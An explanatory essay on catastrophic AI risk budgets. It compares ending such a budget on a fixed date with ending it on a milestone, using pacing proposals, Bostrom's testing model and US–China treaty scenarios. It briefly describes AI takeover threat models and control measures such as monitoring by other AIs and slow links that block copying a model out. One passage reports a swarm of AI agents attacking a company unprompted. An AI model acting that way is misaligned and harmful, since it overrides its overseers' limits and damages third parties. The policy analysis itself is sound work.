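# Ending a catastrophic AI risk budget on a date or on a milestone

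## What a catastrophic AI risk budget is and why it needs an end

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a cap on the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may incur over a stated period. The idea extends ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before anyone analyses particular risks. Most safety limits apply to one product or one hour of operation, whereas a budget covers a whole activity and adds up its risk over a definite period, called the horizon. The horizon can end on a date or when some event happens, and the choice affects how much danger the same percentage allows.

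How strict a given percentage is also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. State laws in California, New York and Illinois define it as a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine AI companies, lists those definitions beside the companies' own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "catastrophic risk" in its main safety policy for something far worse, such as an existential threat, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. A 1 percent budget would be strict for an incident with fifty deaths, but many people would find it intolerable for extinction.

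### Hazard rates, totals and horizons

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Its sum over the horizon is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) likewise gives the chance of surviving to a given date as e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve. The formula is exponential because the danger in year ten matters only if civilisation survives the first nine years.

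If the hazard rate is a constant 0.02 a year, the cumulative hazard H over ten years is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. Over twenty years, H is 0.4 and the chance is about 33 percent. A 20 percent budget would therefore cover ten years but not twenty, even though people behave no differently in the second decade.

Over an endless horizon, any constant hazard rate, however small, makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-term survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough. For example, a rate that starts at 5 percent a year and halves every year adds up to only about 0.07 over all time, a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. But enforcing a budget with no end would require forecasting the hazard rate for the whole future. If the budget has an end, the forecast only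 has to reach that point, so somebody could at least attempt it.

Regulators in other industries mostly avoid the need for an end date by capping the hazard rate at any moment, which is called a risk ceiling, rather than the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. Neither limit has an end date, and neither seems to need one, because an industry can survive an accident, investigate it and tighten its rules. Nobody could do that after an irreversible catastrophe, so the total chance of ever having one matters in a way that the total number of air crashes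 does not.

The total depends more on the horizon for state risk than for step risk, a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accrues for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, while step risk comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a forum for the effective altruism movement, uses an asteroid strike as an example of state risk. A collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait.

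The same entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of step risk. That fits if superintelligence arrives in a single event, but less well if powerful systems work inside companies for months or years beforehand. Training a stronger model is a step risk, but running many copies of a model that its developers cannot fully control is a state risk, because each further month adds danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that delay gives researchers more time to make the transition safer, while state risks from other sources go on accumulating. A budget for AI risk alone leaves out those other sources, so it will tend to make waiting look safer than it is.

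### A worked example: 1 percent per company per month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the most concrete figures. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for government support for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development. The most ambitious of the paper's four options for US regulation would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The paper's sample rule is that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month."

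The project derives the number from a few assumptions, which it offers as an illustration and describes as highly uncertain. It assumes that the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that the regime could cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project arrives at an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

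A ceiling of 1 percent risk per company per month sets a total only when combined with a length of time. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.99 multiplied by itself 54 times is about 0.58, so the ceiling allows about a 42 percent chance of catastrophe, close to the project's 40 percent. But pacing is supposed to make the takeoff longer. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. If the United States spent that whole year going slower, the period would stretch to 30 months, and the same monthly limit would allow about a 60 percent chance of catastrophe.

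| Length of the period | Total risk at 1 percent per company per month | Monthly limit per company that holds the total at 40 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 30 percent | 1.41 percent |
| 18 months | 42 percent | 0.94 percent |
| 24 months | 52 percent | 0.71 percent |
| 30 months | 60 percent | 0.57 percent |

So the 1 percent figure matches a 40 percent total only if the paced takeoff lasts about as long as the unpaced one. The project rounds its numbers, and its proposal doesn't depend on the second decimal place, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.57 percent is large and comes entirely from when the period ends.

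The 60 percent total assumes that every company uses its full allowance every month. It would be nearer 52 percent if half of the danger in the 18-month case were step risk, which comes from a fixed series of training runs, because spreading those runs over 30 months would add nothing to that half. The permitted total could also be higher, because 1 percent is an average. The project expects the early months of takeoff to be safer than the late ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above 1 percent. If three companies used a maximum of 2 percent in full for 18 months, the total would be about 66 percent. Keeping the total to 40 percent would then require a separate cap on the sum.

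The project concedes that even a risk of 1 percent a month is "enormously high" compared with the aviation limit. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors to give low estimates.

### Dates and milestones

A calendar-dated end ends the horizon on a date fixed in advance, such as the last day of 2030. A milestone-triggered end does so when someone judges that a specified event has happened. The certifier is whoever has the authority to make that judgement. A rule can also combine the two by adding a backstop date, on which the rule changes even if the milestone has not been reached.

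Three kinds of milestone recur in discussions of AI risk. An alignment result would be evidence that satisfies the certifier that a class of AI systems reliably does what its developers intend. An international agreement would bind the main AI powers to common limits. A capability level is reached when AI systems become able to do something specified, such as fully automate software engineering. A sound alignment result should lower the hazard rate directly, while an agreement mainly relieves the pressure to race. Reaching a capability level may do neither, and could well raise the hazard rate.

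The AI Futures Project's example has an implicit end of the third kind, since its takeoff period finishes when AI dominates the top human experts. Pacing postpones that event, so the more the regime slows development, the longer the budget has to last and the less risk each company may run per month if the total is to hold. A fixed date would avoid this problem but could exclude the late part of takeoff, which the project expects to be more dangerous. For example, a budget that ended 18 months into a 30-month takeoff would not cover the last 12 months.

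### What closing the horizon does

Choosing a date or a milestone to end the budget doesn't settle what happens afterward. The existing limits on companies might stay in force, with no later risk added to the total. A new budget might begin, with its own cap and horizon. Or the regulator might lift the limits altogether.

Using the project's figures, suppose the budget ends on a date that falls 12 months into an 18-month takeoff, and three companies each carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month. The risk counted by then is about 30 percent in all three cases.

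- If the counting stops and the monthly limit stays, the total over the whole takeoff is still 42 percent, of which the budget records 30.
- If a new budget allows 10 percent for the remaining six months, the total comes to about 37 percent.
- If the regulator lifts the limits and the companies return to the hazard rate implied by a 75 percent risk at full speed, spread evenly over 18 months, the total is about 56 percent.

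A 10 percent budget that is renewed every five years permits a total risk of 19 percent over ten years and 34 percent over twenty. If it can be renewed without limit, it no longer caps the total and works as a risk ceiling with a long accounting period.

An international agreement would be a natural point at which to set a new budget. The AI Futures Project wants domestic pacing to become international pacing if possible. It estimates that domestic pacing can provide at most about a year of extra time, while international pacing could provide years and potentially decades. A monthly risk limit that seems tolerable for one year would add up to far too much risk over twenty, so the new budget would need a lower monthly limit as well as a new end date.

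### Whether anyone has adopted such a budget

Nobody appears to have set a cap with a stated end on the total probability of AI catastrophe. Neither the safety frameworks that AI developers have published nor the laws that refer to them contain one.

They do contain capability thresholds, which are easy to mistake for a risk budget. Koessler and colleagues distinguish these thresholds, which mark what a system can do before extra safeguards become necessary, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a rule that a company must strengthen its security once a model can help a novice build a biological weapon is a capability threshold. It may well reduce risk, but it contains no probability to add up and compare with a budget. Koessler and colleagues accept this because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and capabilities are easier to test.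 They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The unreliability of risk estimates also counts against a risk budget, which depends on them completely.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and none documented a process for setting that tolerance. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not specify what probability of such harm it would accept.

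Several companies have since revised their frameworks, but the 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, with evidence up to June of that year, shows tolerances still based on the severity of harm or on capability. Where numerical limits do appear, they can measure something other than the chance of catastrophe. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists two for xAI, the developer of the Grok models: the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both limits apply to behaviour in a test, and estimating the chance of catastrophe from either would take a good deal of further modelling.

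Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the closest any company has come to committing to a level of risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version tied capability levels to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place. That version did not put an overall number on the acceptable level or state the period it covered. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach. It argued that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. For the same reason, only a government or an agreement among developers can keep total risk within a budget, though a single company can keep to its own share.

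Governments have not set a catastrophic AI risk budget either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Its signatories commit to setting measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, with safety margins, for each type of risk separately, but the commitment includes no total across developers and no end date. The state laws define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and require it to be "foreseeable and material", but they do not specify a numerical probability.

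Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if their competitors do so too. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would decide.

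## The case for ending the budget on a date

If a budget ends on a set date, anyone can check whether it has ended. Nobody has to certify that an alignment technique works, so companies have no certifier to press for an early announcement. For pacing rules in general, the AI Futures Project expects corruption to be easier to catch when a rule is black and white, such as a minimum share of computing power for serving customers, than when it depends on an assessor's judgement, because nobody can prove that the judgement was biased. An end date is about as black and white as a rule can be, but it only removes the judgement about when the budget should end. Somebody still has to estimate the risk that each company runs before then.

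People can also plan around a date. Three companies that shared a 40 percent risk budget over 18 months would know from the first day that each could average 0.94 percent risk a month. If the budget ended on a milestone, the regulator would have to revise that allowance whenever the milestone's forecast date changed.

An end date gives legislators a fixed day to reconsider the limits. Supporters of caution have to win a vote to keep the limits if the law lets them lapse that day, and the companies have to win a vote to remove them if it doesn't. Either side has to argue from the evidence available by then. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, worked like this. Its text required members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

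### Why the time for caution may run out

The more ambitious argument for a date is that a slowdown will eventually collapse, whether or not anyone has solved the safety problem. If so, people should decide in advance how long they have and finish the safety work within that time.

The time available depends first on who is slowing down. If the United States does so alone, the limit is China's progress. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but it estimates that China would take a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that American researchers discovered, so they would have less to copy. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they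 stopped this copying and closed the gaps in their chip export controls. A sensible end date for an American budget could therefore move by a year depending on other policies.

An agreement with China would replace that limit with slower ones. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends such an agreement through a scenario called Plan A, in which the two governments jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the delay couldn't go on much longer.

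Alexander worries mainly that the agreement would fall apart. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them, New START, in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years after it took effect. Alexander concludes that the two countries should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. Two examples don't establish a typical lifespan, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted far longer. But the arms control treaties are the closer comparison, because an AI agreement would require the great powers to restrain themselves in a technology they expect to decide their rivalry.

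China would also have to sign. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade. A fixed term might make a deal easier to accept, since any disadvantage would end when the deal did.

Hidden chips set another limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, because the biggest data centres are too large to hide and sales records lead to most of the rest. Alexander reports the project's calculation that if one side hid the other 1.5 percent and used it to train a military AI, that AI would need "somewhere north of a decade" to start improving itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. It would take that long because, in the scenario, the hidden effort has the equivalent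 of only about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029. However, Plan A makes all AI research public, so the hidden effort would benefit from any new algorithm.

Better hardware and algorithms would eventually make the agreement impossible to enforce. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a training run that now takes a gigawatt data centre would need only about a megawatt of the same chips in ten years. Alexander expects that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, neither country could trust the other, because anyone might be hiding enough computers to do it. Governments could slow this trend with little disruption, but stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Alexander thinks this problem will become pressing within a few decades.

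Alexander also counts state risks from sources other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which Plan A's main text leaves out. Alexander expects these risks to exceed the shrinking danger from AI after "decades and not centuries", and from then on further delay would do more harm than good.

These arguments support a maximum length for a slowdown much better than they support any particular date. They do not imply that AI will be safe when the time runs out, and they concern events that governments could watch for directly. The AI Futures Project, for example, would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A defender of dates can reply that a government that waits for visible signs of collapse will have no time left to prepare, while a date set well before the expected collapse leaves some. Plan A does not rely on a date, since it allows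 development to resume only under certain conditions. Alexander says that once people have AI they can trust to guard against war and defection, most of the time pressure disappears, and superintelligence could wait until 2100 if necessary.

### From six months to a year or two

The best-known proposal for a slowdown with a stated length was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called for all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Six months was a minimum, so the letter left open when the pause would end. No major developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

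Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the proposal "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

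Amodei changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer of 2026 because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) offers another reason to think that a short period could achieve a lot. Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In Bostrom's model, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, before progress slows. A fixed period of a year or two would cover most of the fast progress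 if it began at the right moment, but little of it if it began too early. Bostrom also warns that people who sit through a pointless pause will be less willing to accept a useful one later.

So this case for a year or two depends heavily on when the period starts, and it should start when AI reaches a certain capability level. Amodei doesn't propose an end date either. His plan is to place outside evaluators inside companies, have companies in democratic countries coordinate, and then seek a global arrangement. Amodei and Bostrom do give supporters of an end date an estimate of how long the period should be.

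The employees' letter of July 2026 did not specify how long a slowdown should last. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), the letter's 1,224 signatories asked for the tools to slow development later rather than for a slowdown now, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to act.

### The fear of a permanent ban

One of those signatories, an OpenAI employee who goes by viemccoy, promised to fight against pausing forever and against "endless unachievable gates". The worry is that regulators will demand proof of safety that nobody can supply. If the limits end on a date, they can lapse without that proof.

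Bostrom fears that a pause sold as a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever calling it permanent. People would then lose every benefit that superintelligence might have brought, including cures for those now alive. Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen. First, people often dread an immediate danger far more than a distant one, so leaders who had resolved to launch on a certain date could put it off when that date came, and do the same on the next date. Second, leaders could keep delaying without ever changing their minds. If they are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and by the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them.

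Both mechanisms work just as well whether the budget ends on a date or at a milestone. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended its plan to keep nuclear plants running longer and shut the oldest ones, supposedly for three months. Those plants never reopened, and the last German reactor closed in 2023. Other moratoria have ended, including a US pause on funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, which lasted from 2014 to 2017. Bostrom expects a pause to last longer if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the technology than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. That fits the German case, where an anti-nuclear movement had existed for decades.

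Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single actor dominated AI or an international body had broad discretion over timing. Strict global enforcement makes a permanent ban more likely, because development could not continue elsewhere. Bostrom sees less danger in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a finite period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

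### Danger that remains after the date

A budget that ends on a date ends whether or not the danger has fallen. Bostrom illustrates the problem with a model in which developers do not know how dangerous their system is but can test it repeatedly as they make it safer. A system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test four times in five, while one with a 5 percent chance fails one time in twenty. The best policy in this model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which Bostrom says "no fixed delay can do".

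Defenders of a date can answer that a milestone's advantage depends on good tests and on people acting on the results. Even in the model, the tests cannot reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Bostrom also concedes that a rule allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory but would be hard to write precisely enough. And legislators could still use test results to decide which limits stay in force after the date. But if they don't decide in time, and the limits lapse by default while a dangerous system is in use, the date will have made things worse.

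Companies and countries can also wait for the date to pass. Suppose a budget ends in December and a company is planning a training run with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the company moves the run to January, none of that risk counts against the budget, although the danger to the world is the same. The company could use the waiting time to prepare. The AI Futures Project notes that during a pause companies might generate training data for later use, and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. Under an international agreement, chips that nobody was using to advance AI would pile up as "dry tinder", and AI could advance very fast once the agreement ended.

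Critics of the nuclear deal with Iran made the same complaint. The deal's limits on centrifuges were to last ten years and its main limits on enrichment fifteen, so Iran could in principle comply until they expired and then expand its program. Donald Trump cited these expiry dates when he withdrew the United States in 2018.

However, if Amodei is right about what researchers could do with a year or two, a run that a company postpones for that long would be less dangerous when it happened. A second budget that started the day after the first ended would also count the postponed run. Plan A deals with the sudden rush by having both countries raise the permitted capability level together and in steps. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries also deliberately adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement failed.

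### Who can move the date

Extending a risk budget is more complicated than extending a pause. Suppose that three companies have used up a 40 percent budget after 18 months. If legislators add six months and keep the monthly limit of 0.94 percent per company, the total rises to 49 percent. If they keep the total at 40 percent instead, the companies have no allowance left and must stop. Legislators who extend a budget should therefore say whether they intend to accept more risk or halt development.

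How firm the date is depends on who has the power to make that choice. Companies are poor candidates, because one that was ahead might want to extend the limits on everyone, while one that was behind would want them to end. OpenAI's chief executive and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI companies themselves want neutral, government-backed rules that hold every company to the same limits at the same time.

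A government that sets an end date can change it by passing another law, and a new president may not want to keep a predecessor's promise. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) doubts for similar reasons that an American president could commit the country to a regime lasting a decade. A defender of a fixed date would reply that a change in the law is at least public, so voters can see who moved the date and ask why.

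A treaty can restrict extensions more tightly. New START had a term of ten years and allowed an extension of no more than five. The United States and Russia used all five in 2021, after which they could continue the limits only by making a new agreement. A similar clause in an AI treaty would partly address Bostrom's worry about endless postponement. But it would not keep a country in the treaty until the end date. Russia suspended its participation in New START three years before the treaty was due to expire.

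## The case for ending the budget on a milestone

People set a risk budget because they think AI development could cause a catastrophe. If it could still cause one on the day the budget ends, the original reason for the budget remains. Supporters of a milestone therefore want the budget to last until somebody can show that the danger has fallen.

Legislators who set a date instead would have to guess how long the safety work will take, and even one forecaster's guess can vary widely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that the work could be finished in a few years with the help of a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. He also expects developers to halt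 several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different architecture, but nobody can say in advance how many halts there will be.

A milestone also gives companies that want the limits lifted a reason to pay for safety research, because that research can bring the milestone closer, whereas they could simply wait for a date. This incentive may still be too weak. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest of the AI Futures Project's plan, criticizes the plan for doing too little to reward safety research, even though the plan can succeed only if somebody solves alignment.

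### What a decision-maker gains from tests

Bostrom's model of safety testing quantifies the advantage of waiting for evidence. In the model, developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence and must decide when to deploy it at scale. They don't know how dangerous it is. The chance that it would cause a catastrophe starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The developers consider all seven values equally likely, so their first estimate is the average, 50 percent.

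Safety work then lowers the risk on a fixed schedule, whatever the starting value. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years (about four months). It falls by 25 percent over the next year, then by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that.

Each time the work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They use the result to revise the probabilities of the seven starting values by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Then they launch or keep waiting. Bostrom uses a computer to find the best policy, working backwards through time in steps of about 18 days and comparing launching with waiting at each step.

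The results of the first two tests substantially change the developers' estimate of the risk. The first 20 percent cut in risk lowers their estimate from 50 to 40 percent. A pass on the first test then lowers it to about 24 percent, while a fail raises it to about 64 percent. By the second test, the same safety work has lowered every possible risk by a further 20 percent. Developers who have seen two passes put the risk at about 13 percent, and those who have seen two fails put it at about 56 percent. Without any tests, both groups would put it at 32 percent.

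Since the tests depend on progress rather than dates, most of them come early. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year in the five-year stretch, the first test comes after about ten weeks, the next after seven months, the third after 20 months and the fourth in year six.

For comparison, Bostrom calculates the best policy for developers who face the same seven possibilities but have no tests. They must choose the length of their pause in advance and launch when it ends. The comparison covers eight cases, which differ in the number of years before the system exists and in how fast routine safety research lowers the risk. That rate applies before the system exists and again during the five-year stretch.

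| Years until AGI | Routine cut in risk per year | Best fixed pause | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
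| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Tests improve the expected outcome in all eight cases, by 0.06 to 3.58 percent. Bostrom explains that the gains are small partly because the model's tests are rare and not very sensitive. He adds that real tests could also help by showing researchers what to fix.

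The averages don't show how much the wait under testing depends on a system's starting risk. When the system exists from the start and routine research cuts risk by 5 percent a year, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years, whatever the starting risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that started at 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that started at 99 percent. The fixed pause is therefore too long for the safer system and too short for the more dangerous one.

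The comparison also makes assumptions that favor fixed pauses. The developers know the schedule of safety progress in advance, and their pause starts on the day the system exists. Legislators who wrote a calendar date into law years earlier would know neither the schedule nor that day.

However, tests do not always lower the risk. When the system exists from the start and routine research cuts risk by 10 percent a year, tests shorten the average pause by about two years, and the risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. This happens because Bostrom's policy maximises the expected value of life for people now alive, rather than minimising risk. Some of those people die each year while they wait for the medicine that superintelligence might bring. A system that started at 99 percent risk and launched after the average wait of 8.9 years would still have about a 38 percent chance of causing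 catastrophe.

So the model supports using evidence to decide when to launch, but it doesn't show that the evidence will ever justify a low estimate of risk. A risk budget would have to set its own limit on that estimate. Suppose legislators required the estimate to fall below 10 percent before the budget could end. With the slower schedule, three passes would bring it to about 8.5 percent after 20 months, but one fail among the three would leave it above the limit.

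Bostrom says all of this depends on decision-makers being "willing and able" to let the test results change what they do. If they launch on the planned day regardless, the tests only add paperwork to a fixed pause. Writing the milestone into law could commit them in advance, because they would have to repeal the law to ignore a failed test.

### What the main proposals wait for

None of the best-known proposals for halting the development of superintelligence would end the halt on a fixed date. Their conditions for ending it differ, though, and some are much easier to check than others.

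Tens of thousands of people signed a statement, launched by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the institute's own summary, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Hardin (2026) writes that the ban would last until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable" and has public support.

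Those two wordings set different conditions. A survey could establish what most scientists believe, but nobody can directly observe that a superintelligence is reliably safe, especially before it exists. The statement's version would therefore be easier to apply, although somebody would still have to decide which scientists to ask and how large a majority counts as broad.

The second condition, public support, is presumably there because everyone would bear the risk and so should have a say in taking it. Hardin cites a poll and writes that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public support. Voters might, however, withhold support for reasons other than danger. If they rejected a safe superintelligence because they feared for their jobs, the prohibition would outlast the danger that justified it. Voters could not end the prohibition early on their own, because the scientists would also have to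 agree.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement to put such a prohibition into practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The aim is to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, because Scher and colleagues expect that superintelligence could follow within months or a few years.

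Scher and colleagues give more than one condition for ending the halt. In one place, it lasts until AI development "can proceed without these risks", which include extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious people. Read literally, that condition is almost impossible to meet, because people can already misuse today's models. Elsewhere, the halt lasts "until proper mitigation efforts are developed and implemented", which good safeguards could satisfy even if some danger remained. A treaty would have to choose between the two conditions, and the choice could change the length of the halt by decades. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, so the two rivals would probably have to agree that the condition had been met.

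The conditions in the AI Futures Project's Plan A get stricter as AI gets more capable. After an initial pause, the two countries raise the permitted level of capability together until the mid-2030s, when they pause again at AI that matches or beats the top human experts. Until then, safety depends mainly on control, which means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they want to. According to *Introducing Plan A*, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything a system did, and the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

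Control methods would not contain a superintelligence, so the later conditions concern alignment. Humans would hand AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons only once they were "very certain that AIs are fully aligned". Going on to superintelligence would also require an alignment plan that provably works for one. The scenario reaches both points around 2040, but 80,000 Hours reports that "if alignment remains unsolved, Plan A permits the pause to continue indefinitely."

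These conditions would still leave considerable danger. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. That is a forecast rather than a cap, but it suggests roughly how large a budget the plan would need. The AI Futures Project's example of pacing in the United States alone assumed around a 40 percent chance of AI takeover, so it would need a much larger budget.

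A milestone can also be used to set when the limits begin. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes a treaty that would restrict AI development only when models are close to being able to threaten the whole world. Bostrom and Amodei both think the value of a short pause depends on starting it at the right moment, and a milestone like this could mark that moment better than a date. It also makes more sense to start a budget at a capability level than to end one there, since AI tends to become more dangerous when it reaches that level.

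### If the condition is never met

The obvious objection is that a demanding condition may never be met, so the budget would never end. This could happen even if everyone acted in good faith. On Bostrom's slower schedule, a system that started at 99 percent risk would still be at about 40 percent after six years and four months. From then on, the risk would fall by only 2 percent a year, taking almost 70 more years to reach 10 percent and more than 180 to reach 1 percent. Most people now alive would die before the risk reached 10 percent, and all of them would die before it reached 1 percent.

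Companies can also use up a risk budget before the milestone arrives. If three companies had used up a 40 percent budget after 18 months, for example, they would have to stop even if the milestone were years away.

A regulator could avoid this by letting the companies use a fixed share of the remaining budget each month. At 5 percent, each company could run a risk of about 0.85 percent in the first month, 0.36 percent in the eighteenth and 0.19 percent in the thirtieth. The total risk would never pass 40 percent, however long the milestone took, and the regulator wouldn't have to forecast when it would come. But the allowance would shrink just as the AI Futures Project expects development to become more dangerous. Unless the companies made their work safer very quickly, they would have to stop anyway.

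Some proponents accept a very long wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has helped to make it safe. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry. They think it is worthwhile because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

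Soares also doubts that the work Plan A relies on would succeed. In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that humans who work on alignment with AI's help are "likely to converge on wrong answers". Soares would prefer a complete shutdown of frontier development, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, and hopes that trying Plan A might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch.

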